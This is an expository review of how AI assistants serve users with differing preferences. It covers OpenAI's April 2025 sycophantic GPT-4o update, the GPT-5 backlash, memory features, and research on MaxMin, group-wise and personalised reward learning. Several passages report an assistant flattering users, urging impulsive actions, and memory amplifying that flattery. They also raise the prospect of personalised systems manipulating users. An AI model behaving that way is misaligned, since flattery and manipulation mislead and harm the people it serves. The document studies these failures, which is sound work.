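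Asking users questions can also make them less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half answered two questions about their preferences before getting a recommendation. Some recommendations broke a requirement stated in the task, such as installation within a week. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They also spent less time reviewing each recommendation (55 seconds compared with 81). They were more likely to accept a faulty recommendation if the fault concerned something they had been asked about (60% compared with 43%).

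At those rates, clarifying questions would have to cut the share of faulty answers by a quarter to keep people from accepting more faulty answers than before. Questions that uncover a serious risk could easily cut it by more than that, but questions about minor preferences might not.

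## What deployed products and surveys show

A change to the default behaviour of a popular assistant reaches hundreds of millions of people, whatever each of them wanted. OpenAI has described several such changes to ChatGPT, including two that went badly.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

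OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had limited flattery.

Before launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version and the rest kept the old one. The test compared aggregate measures such as ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

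OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised users a choice of personalities, saying that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". That may well be true, but this episode is weak evidence for it. The same statement blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which would have caused trouble even if all users had been alike. People can give a thumbs-up to a flattering reply that later harms them, so training a separate model on each person's ratings would not have helped.

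The A/B test could also have missed harm to a small group that disliked the update. Suppose 100,000 users get each version, about half of them are satisfied, and satisfaction falls by 5 percentage points in a group that makes up 1% of users. Overall satisfaction would fall by 0.05 points, far less than the test can detect. Even a separate analysis of the group, with 1,000 members given each version, would miss the drop about 40% of the time.

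The risk of flattery also depends on the topic. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic analysis of how people ask its assistant, Claude, for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, two topics that Anthropic described as exceptions. A single rate for all topics would therefore understate the risk for someone who mostly asks about relationships.

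### GPT-5 and the users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed eight older models, including GPT-4o. TechRound reports that GPT-5 came with four optional personalities (Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd), so users could already choose between some styles when complaints began.

Some of those complaints were intense. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Within a day OpenAI had decided to restore the model, as Roth reported in *OpenAI brings back ChatGPT 4o after users miss parasocial relationship with it* (2025), but only paying users got it back.

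Ten thousand upvotes amount to one for every 50,000 of the weekly users that OpenAI had reported in April. People with strong feelings are much more likely to post and vote, so the thread can't show how common the complaint was. Other users were pleased. Lin (2025), in *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, a short study of the online reaction, notes that a large proportion praised GPT-5 as more professional and capable. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described users as polarised, with strong opinions on both sides, in an interview quoted in Futurism's *What Obsession?*

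Some of the anger was about a fault in the automatic switch that GPT-5 used to decide which model should answer each request. The switch broke for part of launch day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", according to a company update reproduced by Willison (2025). Other users had lost models that they relied on for work, and any replacement would have disrupted them for a while. A blind comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 on users' own requests, repeated a few weeks later, could have separated a lasting preference for GPT-4o from annoyance at the change.

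For users who did have a lasting preference for the older model, replacing it was an aggregation failure as measured by preference, because a model they liked better already existed. It is less clear whether they were worse off in other ways. OpenAI had made GPT-5 less sycophantic, and the warmth people missed may have been partly the flattery the company was trying to remove.

Some people who were attached to GPT-4o noticed little difference. The journalist Joanna Stern contacted several ChatGPT users, including some who considered themselves in a relationship with their chatbot, and they told her this was because ChatGPT's memory had preserved its quirks, favourite phrases and inside jokes. These are only a few anecdotes, but they suggest that stored information about a user can soften the effect of a change in the default.

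### How small was the minority?

OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It had earlier restored the model for "a subset of Plus and Pro users" on its two main paid plans. These subscribers wanted more time to move creative work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. By the time of the announcement, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026).

That figure probably understates how many people would have preferred GPT-4o, because free users could not select it and anyone who had left ChatGPT over the change was no longer counted. If the 0.1% refers to all users and one in twenty of them paid, 2% of those who had the option were using it on a given day. But the figure would also include people who chose GPT-4o out of habit rather than preference.

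The 0.1% is still a lot of people. Fortune (2026) put it at about 100,000, using an estimate of 100 million daily users. ChatGPT has kept growing since, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, 0.1% of whom would be 1.2 million people.

By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o, users could adjust the newer models' tone, but some still protested. They told Fortune's reporters and other users online that GPT-5.2 did not connect with them as GPT-4o had, partly because of safeguards that discourage the kind of relationship they had with the older model. A warmth setting can't meet that objection because OpenAI sets the safeguards for all users.

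### Retuning a single default

OpenAI has kept adjusting the default style. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five changes in the first five months of 2026 to Instant, the version of the model that replies quickly:

| Date | Intended change |
|---|---|
| 22 January | More conversational, with a tone better suited to the context |
| 10 February | More measured and grounded, with the most important information first |
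| 3 March | Fewer unnecessary refusals to engage, caveats and overconfident phrases |
| 16 March | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May | Easier to read, with fewer long or bullet-heavy answers |

Some of these changes probably helped nearly everyone; few people are likely to miss the teasers, for example. Length and warmth are matters of taste, so any new default will move away from what some users want. The notes give no results for different kinds of user, so they can't show which users the changes helped or hurt.

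One change did hurt an identifiable group of users. OpenAI's "Thinking" models reason before they answer, and users can choose for how long. On 10 January 2026, the company shortened the Standard and Light settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking after observing that users preferred faster responses. By mistake, it also shortened Extended, the setting for people who had specifically asked for more reasoning, and didn't restore it until 4 February. OpenAI did not report how much worse those users' answers were. Because the episode was an accident, it is weak evidence of how often averaging causes harm, but it illustrates how a preference for speed among most users can affect people who have explicitly opted out.

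OpenAI now gives teenagers a different default from adults, without requiring them to change any settings. In December 2025, it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. Under these principles, the model should, among other things, encourage teenagers to involve a trusted adult when there are signs of danger. By the end of January 2026, the company was using age prediction to identify under-18s in most markets. Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers presumably get the teenage default.

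### Settings and memory in late 2026

ChatGPT users can now change the default in several ways:

- **Personality.** OpenAI's help pages list six alternatives to the default style: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical.
- **Characteristics.** Since December 2025, users have also been able to ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headings and lists, as described in Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.
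- **Custom instructions.** Users can write their own standing requests, such as "keep answers under 100 words".
- **Memory.** ChatGPT stores facts and preferences from earlier conversations and uses them in new ones.

These work together but sometimes conflict. A stored memory that someone prefers serious answers may override the Quirky personality. Requests during a conversation can also change the style.

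The personalities affect only how ChatGPT communicates. When a user asks whether an hour without a reply to a text message is a bad sign, the Efficient personality answers that an hour's silence "is not unusual", while the Friendly one offers some comfort first, but both give the same advice. Choosing a style can therefore help someone who finds the default too wordy or too cold, but not someone for whom the advice itself is dangerous, such as the 17-year-old recovering from anorexia in *Safe for Whom?*, who would have got the same diet plan in a different tone.

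Memory can change the substance of an answer. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, in April 2024, mostly stored what users told it to remember. A year later, ChatGPT began drawing on past conversations by itself. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a further version, launched in June 2026, that builds a summary of each user in the background and revises it as their circumstances change. Users can read and correct the summary.

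In one of the company's examples, a diver asks what to buy so that an underwater camera can control its flash automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a long checklist for several types of equipment, and the diver, like anyone else who asks, has to work out what fits. With memory, it recalls the diver's camera, housing and flashes, and recommends a particular part.

Memory can make an answer worse than a generic one. In another example, a user back home in California asks for a takeaway that is still open, and the assistant recommends restaurants in Singapore because its memories are outdated. In 2025, OpenAI also found cases in which memory made flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this was widespread.

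OpenAI chose these examples, and its tests check whether ChatGPT recalls the right facts, follows known preferences and keeps track of time, but not whether people end up better off. Paying users in the US got the new system first, and free users had to wait until OpenAI had cut the system's computing needs to about a fifth. As with the return of GPT-4o, people who didn't pay stayed with the generic product for longer.

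Users can also avoid personalisation. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT вас не забув* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from September, ChatGPT's temporary chats do not use memories or custom instructions by default. Users who want a personalised temporary chat have to choose one before sending the first message.

### Asking the public about the default

A survey can reach people who neither complained about a product nor kept using it, whom complaints and usage figures miss. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests for which people might reasonably disagree about the right answer. For each request, they ranked four possible answers, three of which OpenAI had generated to reflect different opinions. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

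On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. So even on requests selected for being contentious, one written standard matched most people's choices. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that people's values cluster around a balanced answer.

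But this average could hide a badly served minority. It would be the same if four fifths of people agreed with the Spec 90% of the time and the remaining fifth agreed only 40% of the time. The Spec may also explain only part of this agreement, because the model that applied it had already learned from data about human preferences. All participants could read English, and about a third lived in the US.

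OpenAI acknowledges that on some questions "no single default will satisfy everyone", and raises the possibility of several defaults for people with different values. It also declined some changes that participants' rankings supported. Participants had judged each answer separately, without considering risks that appear only at scale, such as mass political manipulation. Because of such risks, a default that every user prefers could still be bad for the public.

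### What gets lost in a summary of the crowd

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by OpenAI researchers, collected about 15,000 criteria in which the same participants explained what they wanted from answers to 986 requests. Participants rated how important it was for an answer to meet or avoid each criterion. For each request, the researchers kept one full list and made a short version with up to four highly rated criteria that didn't conflict.

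One request was about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. The full list includes demands for arguments on each side and for a clear, one-sided position. Participants who rated these demands gave each a positive rating on average. The short list keeps only the first, so an assistant trained on it would have no reason to take a position. The researchers warn that the short lists often reflect the biases of dominant perspectives.

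They then tested the criteria on 982 people, who ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. They scored each answer by how well it met the criteria, and compared the scores with people's choices:

| Compared with | How often the higher-scoring answer ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Individual participants' choices | A little over 60% |
| The crowd's combined ranking, full lists | 75% |
| The crowd's combined ranking, short lists | 76% |

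The short lists did as well as the full ones, but the dropped criteria may still have mattered to the people who wrote them. Like the short lists, the full ones produce a single score per answer, based on average ratings.

The gap between 60% and 75% allows a rough estimate of how divided people were. Suppose 70% of people agree with the crowd's order on a typical pair of answers. A score that matches the crowd's order 75% of the time would then match an individual's choice about 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60% of the time, close to the observed figure. On that assumption, even a perfect model of the crowd would predict an individual's choice only 70% of the time.

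Lasting disagreement doesn't explain all of that 30% shortfall. People ranked three versions of the same original answer, so many choices must have been close, and nobody judged the same pair twice. The answers in the earlier survey differed much more, which may be why agreement there was higher.

Neither study asked people whether they wanted an assistant to adapt to them. Choosing an answer for a hypothetical user is also different from deciding what an assistant should remember about oneself. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came closer to making that decision, and they more often preferred answers that left out their saved information. But the assistant in that study used saved information wherever it could, so participants may have disliked irrelevant details more than they wanted the same answer as everyone else.

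## Experiments that train for groups or for individuals

Settings and memory adapt an assistant after training, but researchers have also changed the training itself. The smallest change is to keep one model for everyone and train it for the group it serves worst.

### One model for the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, took this goal from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which judges an outcome by how well the worst-off do. Their method has two parts:

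1. It sorts annotators into groups by alternating between two steps. One fits a separate reward model to each group's choices, and the other reassigns annotators to the group whose model best predicts what they chose.
2. It trains the language model to maximise

(lowest average reward of any group) − (penalty weight) × (drift from the starting model)

In practice, reinforcement learning uses the reward model of whichever group is doing worst at the time. Once that group catches up, training may switch to another group's reward model.

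The paper also proves a lower bound on how much worse ordinary RLHF serves a group than a model trained for that group alone would. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data falls. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for ordinary RLHF, but MaxMin training can't eliminate the shortfall either. In the earlier example with utilities (1, 0) and (0, 1), it gives each group half the utility that a separate model would.

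They illustrated the problem by training GPT-2, a small early language model, to write film reviews. A majority of the simulated users wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF made the reviews very positive but did not optimise for their length.

Training for the worst-served group requires identifying it, which is harder than it sounds. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of students get a utility of 0.1 from other content and 20% get a utility of 1 from grant information. With no drift penalty, MaxMin training would show the grant information only 9% of the time, because showing it more often would make the richer majority the worst-served group. Both groups would then average 0.09, less than half the overall average of 0.20 that students would get if the assistant always showed the grant information.

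The result also depends on where each group's scores start. For example, adding 1 to all the majority's scores would fit the data equally well, but the minority would then always count as worst served, and the trained model would show the grant information every time. A developer could avoid this by comparing each group's score with the best score that group could have had.

### When the worst-served group is also small

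*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin training served the minority almost as well as the majority only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data.

The likely cause is that each group has its own reward model. A reward model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons it is fitted to, so if a group supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its reward model has roughly ten times the error of one fitted to all of them. When that group is also the worst served, the language model is trained to raise the least reliable scores.

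SharedRep-RLHF, by Mukherjee and colleagues, has the same MaxMin goal but learns a small set of traits from everyone's comparisons and models each group's reward as a weighted mix of those traits. For example, the majority's data can help the model learn what a positive review looks like, so the minority's few comparisons are needed only to estimate how much that group cares about positivity.

They tested it on film reviews and on school maths problems, where the simulated minority mostly wanted a tutor that asks guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score. A model trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths.

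| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

With a minority of 1%, shared traits closed a little under half of the gap to the ideal on reviews. On maths, MaxMin was ahead once the minority reached 15%. This is plausible, since a group with enough data may do better with its own reward model. But MaxMin's maths scores also fluctuate as the minority grows, by far more than the reported margins of error of about 0.003. The scores may depend heavily on the particular training run, in which case MaxMin's lead could be due to chance.

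The simulated groups also suited the method because they had traits in common. Both groups of review readers valued brevity to some extent, and both groups of maths students gave correctness a weight of 20%. If a minority shared no traits with the majority, the method would reduce to MaxMin.

A more basic limitation of simulated groups is that they can't show whether real users divide the same way. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) programmed 20 raters to prefer concise answers, 20 to prefer detailed ones and 20 to prefer technical ones. Training a separate reward model for each inferred group raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9%. Such an experiment can show that a method finds divisions when they exist, but this test was easier because the method sorted raters partly by the length of the answers they preferred, and length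 was one of the things that defined the groups. All three groups were the same size, so the experiment also can't support the paper's conclusion that majorities crowd out minorities.

### Different answers for different groups

A developer who knows which groups a user belongs to doesn't need to give everyone the same model. If the groups don't overlap, the developer can run Nash learning separately in each. But real groups do overlap. A 50-year-old woman who works from home belongs to at least three groups, which may prefer different answers, but she gets only one. Treating every combination as its own group would divide the data too finely, since 20 overlapping groups can produce about a million combinations.

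Brodkey and colleagues designed Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) for this situation. It needs one comparison per user and works as follows for a single prompt with a fixed set of possible answers:

1. Every group, including a group that contains everybody, gets a "specialist". This is a set of probabilities for the answers, which starts out equal to the starting model's.
2. When a user arrives, GLHF mixes the specialists of all the groups that the user belongs to, giving some more weight than others.
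3. It draws one answer from this mixture and another at random from the rest, and asks the user to choose.
4. Each of those specialists shifts probability from the losing answer to the winning one. A specialist also gains weight if it favoured the winner over the loser more strongly than the mixture did, and loses weight if it favoured the winner less strongly.
5. After the last user, GLHF averages the mixtures from all rounds. A new user gets the average for people with the same memberships.

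Throughout, the probabilities must stay within a fixed distance of the starting model.

Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough data, no single policy applied to a whole group would beat GLHF's by more than a small margin in that group's comparisons. This holds for every group at once, so each group's distortion, measured against the best single policy for that group, has the same limit as Nash learning's distortion for the whole population (2.34 at steepness 4.6). If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer and the drift limit lets the model always give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. Because each group has its own benchmark, the method doesn't require comparing one group's scores with another's.

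The guarantee is weaker for smaller groups, though the number of groups hardly affects it. For a group that makes up 1% of users, the margin is roughly ten times as large as for the whole population. The guarantee also requires much more data than the experiments so far have used. For people aged 45 or over in the coffee study described below, the formula limits the margin to about 2.5 at 95% confidence, which rules nothing out because a margin can't exceed 1. Reducing that limit to 0.1 would take nearly 200,000 people in that age group.

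### The coffee study

The coffee study tests whether GLHF works with far less data than its theory requires. The data come from a public tasting in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. Brodkey and colleagues set aside 375 people to help choose the groups and used the other 3,369 for the experiment. They simulated one comparison per person by assuming each person would choose the coffee they had rated higher. They then trained on nine tenths of the people, tested on the rest, and repeated this with many splits.

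The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with children, people who worked from home, and people who rated their own coffee expertise at 4 or lower. Because of the drift limit, no policy could serve any one coffee more than about 73% of the time.

| Policy | Distortion for the worst-served group | That group's share of its best possible average |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 93% |
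| A coffee chosen uniformly at random | 1.12 | 89% |
| GLHF without group information | 1.25 | 80% |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 78% |

Learning from the whole population left the worst-served group worse off than no learning. Both population-wide methods raised average welfare above that of a random coffee, but lowered it for several groups. The losses to groups grew when these methods had more freedom to depart from the random starting point. Nash learning then served the population better overall, but served older people, women and people with less expertise worse. GLHF's worst-group distortion fell as it was given more freedom.

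Little of this shows up in the average. For everyone together, the distortion was 1.005 with Nash learning and 0.992 with GLHF, so group information raised average welfare by only about 1%. A distortion can fall below 1 here because everyone gets the same mixture of coffees in the benchmark. A developer who looked only at the average could reasonably decide that group information wasn't worth the trouble.

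Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly by judgement, after exploring the full dataset. They looked for groups whose preferences ran against the population's, and this held for three of the five subgroups among the people set aside. The study therefore shows how much group information can help when groups differ, but not how often they do. Four coffees also differ in much simpler ways than an assistant's possible answers do.

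A companion experiment tested something closer to an assistant, but with simulated people. A language model played 16 personas and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. The worst-group distortion was 1.07 with GLHF, 1.36 with Nash learning and 1.74 with a random answer. This time, learning from the whole population helped the worst-served group. One reason is that two of the six answers were factually wrong and almost no persona liked them best, so avoiding them suited nearly all of the personas.

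### Learning one person's taste

Group labels miss most of the lasting differences between people, so other researchers train models on each person's choices. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, give each user an embedding, a set of numbers that the language model processes before the prompt. The embedding works rather like a written instruction, but training finds the numbers that best explain the user's choices.

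Each embedding consists of a part that all users share and a personal offset. The model learns to predict choices with and without the offset, so the shared part works alone for new users. With many users, an embedding can instead be a weighted mix of 10 or 100 common patterns, which leaves fewer numbers to learn for each person.

Li and colleagues first tried this on ten annotators of summaries. They simulated the annotators' preferences so that seven always chose the longer summary and three always chose the shorter. After training, the model produced empty summaries for those three. The researchers count this as ideal behaviour, because nothing is shorter than an empty summary. The result also illustrates a danger of fitting one person's choices too literally. Nobody who likes short summaries wants an empty one, but choosing the shorter of two summaries doesn't show when a summary becomes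 too short.

A simpler option is to describe the user's preferences in the prompt. Li and colleagues compared this with learned embeddings, using six simulated users with known tastes, such as a preference for concise or unfriendly answers. On average, answers from the model with learned embeddings beat those from a model with the true preference in its prompt 70% of the time. The result might differ now, because the model they used, Tulu-7B, was small and today's models follow written instructions much better.

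The third test used the PRISM data, which come from real people. Li and colleagues compared three versions of their method with ordinary training that also had each person's profile and stated preferences in the prompt. Their versions won 62% to 66% of the time. But the test covered only 76 prompts from 20 people, which gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and it counted ties as wins for both sides. GPT-4o judged the answers by playing the part of each participant, so no participant saw them. Half of the 20 people had supplied no training data, so any gain for them can't have come from learning their individual tastes.

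### When there is something to gain

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on three datasets, only one of which has judgements by real people. They measured how often each user agrees with the majority vote, which shows how much room a dataset leaves for personalisation.

| Dataset | Users | Agreement with the majority vote | Effect of personalised reward models |
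|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Six simulated users with opposite tastes | 51–59% | Large gain in accuracy |
| Personal-LLM | Eight existing reward models acting as users | 33–93% | Large gain in accuracy |
| TL;DR | Five people who compared summaries | 81–87% | Little or no gain |

The benefit was largest for users whose preferences differed most from the majority's. One simulated user in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. An ordinary reward model served this user badly, while one trained only on the user's own choices served them well. A method that also learned from other users was the most accurate on average, but it helped this user only partly.

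Dong and colleagues also took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning tests and trained it further on one user's preferences. Its scores on those tests fell by up to 20%. This happened with both simulated datasets but not with TL;DR, the only data from real people, where personalisation did little damage but also brought little benefit.

Some of the damage may come from further training on narrow data, which could weaken a reward model even if the data came from many people. Training the same model on pooled choices from the same dataset would show how much of the damage comes from personalisation itself.

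### Negative results with real users

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for individual tastes in larger sets of real choices. They learned a correction to an existing reward model's scores, with one part shared by all users and another specific to each person. They then removed the personal part to see how much it contributed.

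The personal part of the correction did not detectably improve predictions. On 200 users from Community Alignment, who had typically made 225 comparisons each, the original reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices and the corrected one predicted 67%. Removing the personal part changed the corrected model's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The result was the same for users with at least 250 comparisons. In both Community Alignment and PRISM, a correction fitted to a random other person predicted someone's choices about as well as their own correction did.

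The researchers also tried few-shot adaptation, which adjusts a model to a new user from a small number of examples. With five comparisons, accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points. With more comparisons, up to 50, the loss shrank towards zero but never became a gain. This is the result we would expect from the earlier arithmetic about noisy ratings.

Eldagla and colleagues checked whether their method could detect individual tastes that were known to exist, since a failure to find any could simply mean the method was poor. With 60 simulated users who had conflicting preferences, a shared correction predicted 52% of choices, while a personal one predicted 91%. When they added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method therefore works when individual tastes are strong and take a simple form.

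One way to partly reconcile this with the evidence that people differ in lasting ways is that most disagreement in these datasets is noise. But in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68% of their own choices, so a perfect model of each person could predict up to 80% of choices, well above the 67% that the shared correction achieved. Some of that gap could still come from shared preferences that the reward model misses.

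The reward model is another possible explanation. Its developers trained it to predict a single ranking for everyone, so its internal representation of an answer may leave out the features on which people differ, in which case no correction built on that representation could recover them.

Pairwise comparisons also remove differences in how strict annotators are, since strictness has no effect on which of two answers someone prefers. These differences are easy to learn, and learning them may account for some of the gain in *Jury Learning*.

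These results are stronger evidence than Li and colleagues' reported wins on PRISM, because they are based on real people's held-out choices instead of a language model's guesses about them. They also cast doubt on some earlier positive findings. Eldagla and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published accuracy of LoRe, a well-known method that builds each user's reward from a few shared components. LoRe's developers told them that a data preparation bug had affected the original figures. On the corrected data, LoRe predicted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but only 61% of new ones, fewer than the reward model it started from.

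Judges that are larger or are given a description of the user aren't reliably better at judging for individuals. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual preferences in three subject areas, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 66% to 75%, while a version with 20 billion scored 63% to 67%. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), which used data from Amazon, Yelp and Google reviews, a judge with a description of the user in its prompt chose among 64 candidate texts. Measured by word overlap with a reference text, its choices achieved only 1% to 2% of the possible improvement over a random choice, and a judge without the description did no worse.

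### Do people like the personalised answers?

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) found problems at every step of the approach closest to today's chat assistants. In this approach, a model collects facts about a user from old conversations, picks the relevant ones and uses them in a new answer.

Many of the facts were wrong or poorly supported. A model might conclude from a single translation request that the user "is learning French", or treat five years of marketing experience in a fictional cover letter as the user's own. Models also used too many facts. They considered 40% to 60% of the facts relevant to a given question, while human annotators considered about 20% relevant.

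For the last step, the researchers gave five models only the facts that most annotators had judged relevant. Even then, annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than generic ones. The best models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored only slightly above neutral on average, and personalisation made some open models' answers worse. Language models acting as judges rated the personalised answers higher than people did. Several open models gave higher ratings to answers that openly mentioned a fact about the user, which made no difference to the human annotators' ratings.

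The judges in this study were three outside annotators, not the users, and the questions came from a separate dataset. A user might value a reference to their own situation that a stranger would find pointless. But the result agrees with that of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, whose participants judged answers written for them.

Some of these faults look easy to fix. In a small trial, Zhang, Liu and August trained a checker on the human judgements and sent doubtful facts back for revision. The share of facts that annotators accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. Training a small model to recognise when a fact matters raised the precision of its selections from 27% to 61%. Predicting which personalised answers people would like proved harder. Reward models trained for this reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings.

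### The case for personalised preferences

Gârbacea argues that, despite such difficulties, language models should learn individual preferences instead of aggregated ones, because people with minority preferences would get better answers while everyone else's stayed as good as before. Gârbacea also considers this fairer, since pooled training makes people from under-represented groups adapt to norms that others set. Personalisation would also save users from repeating the same instructions and let them decide for themselves what counts as a helpful answer.

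The first claim holds only if the system learns people's preferences correctly. Someone with ordinary tastes can end up worse off if the model misinterprets five of their choices or wrongly infers that they are learning French. Dong and colleagues' results also suggest that some users could get answers that are better in style but less reliable.

Gârbacea's main evidence for large benefits is an improvement of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark built from users' past texts and activity. LaMP mostly measures how well a model matches what a user wrote or chose before. This is useful for drafting an email in someone's voice, but a model can match a person's writing without giving answers that person prefers.

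Gârbacea responds to the objection that most users are already satisfied by arguing that they have never had a personalised assistant to compare with, and that high average satisfaction can hide a badly served minority. The coffee study shows that the second point is right. The first is now less convincing because later studies compared personalised and generic answers side by side, and people often didn't prefer the personalised ones.

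### Data, privacy and flattery

The best-supported objection to training for individuals is that data on each person are sparse. Gârbacea answers that a system can learn from similar users, choose its questions carefully and adapt from a few examples, and that it can store each person's adjustments in little space. Dong and colleagues offer some support, as one method they tested on simulated users came close to the best achievable accuracy for a new user with 30 to 300 comparisons. But simulated users never contradict themselves. Eldagla and colleagues used real choices and found no gain from 50 comparisons, and few people would make even that many to set up an assistant.

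The tests of advice suggest that facts that users state about themselves may be a better source of information than their comparisons of answers. For example, one sentence about a past eating disorder can be more useful than hundreds of choices between answers on other subjects.

Facts about health or money are also the ones that people have most reason to keep private. Gârbacea adds that a system can use seemingly harmless preferences to infer sensitive information that users never disclosed, such as their political views or health conditions. The proposed remedies are to collect less data, keep it on users' devices where possible, and add noise so that nobody can recover any one person's data. Each remedy makes it harder to learn unusual tastes, and strong noise weakened the recommenders that Parsarad and Wagner tested.

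Personalisation risks flattery because a system that learns what one person approves of can also learn what that person likes to hear. Gârbacea also warns that a system could use its knowledge of someone's weaknesses to manipulate them, or gradually shift their preferences towards whatever suits the system's owner. A uniform assistant influences people too, by pressing everyone towards the same norms, but that doesn't show that the two risks are equally serious. OpenAI's April 2025 update flattered users without any personal tuning, so avoiding personalisation doesn't prevent flattery. However, the company also found that memory sometimes made flattery worse, which suggests that personalisation can add to the problem.

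### Narrower views and shared standards

An assistant that learns someone's opinions could keep confirming them. It might do more harm than a recommender that does the same, because it also summarises and interprets what people read. Gârbacea worries that people could get stuck with their current values, and that public debate would suffer if everyone saw a different version of the facts.

Generic assistants may narrow views in another way. Gârbacea cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a disputed question. A generic assistant could therefore reduce the variety of opinion, while a personalised one could preserve that variety but keep each person from encountering it. This argument relies mostly on analogies with recommender systems and on short studies. Measuring the effect would require tracking opinions over months among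 people using personalised assistants and people using generic ones.

The remaining objection is that personalisation could make developers less accountable. Regulators can test a single model and hold its developer to the result, but if a billion users each have a slightly different version, testing the generic one may reveal little about what any of them sees. Gârbacea argues that this objection rests on a false dichotomy, because a system can adapt its style to each user while keeping the same commitments to accuracy and safety.

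### Personalising within fixed limits

This is the idea behind bounded personalisation, which Gârbacea sets out in three levels:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Personalise freely | Style, tone, length, format, assumed expertise |
| Personalise with safeguards | Questions of values, sensitive subjects, vulnerable users |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, refusal to help harm others |

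Users could also see, correct and delete what the system has learned about them, and the system would have to keep showing them a range of views.

The levels are harder to separate in training than in theory. The simulated preferences in P-SOUPS concern expertise, informativeness and style, which all belong to the first level, but fitting a reward model to them lowered its scores on safety and reasoning. Developers therefore can't assume that a system is safe because they personalised only its style. They would have to test the personalised versions, or apply a common safety check to every answer before a personal model chooses among those that pass.

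A common check also shouldn't mean giving everyone identical content, which was the problem with the diet plan in *Safe for Whom?* The standard that nobody should get advice likely to harm them can stay the same, but applying it requires knowing something about the person.

Fixed limits also give everyone the same answer, and some people will object to them, as some of those who missed GPT-4o did. Gârbacea suggests setting the limits through open deliberation that people can contest, much as societies make laws despite disagreeing about values. People who disagreed with the outcome would still have to live with the limits, even if the assistant suited them well in other ways.
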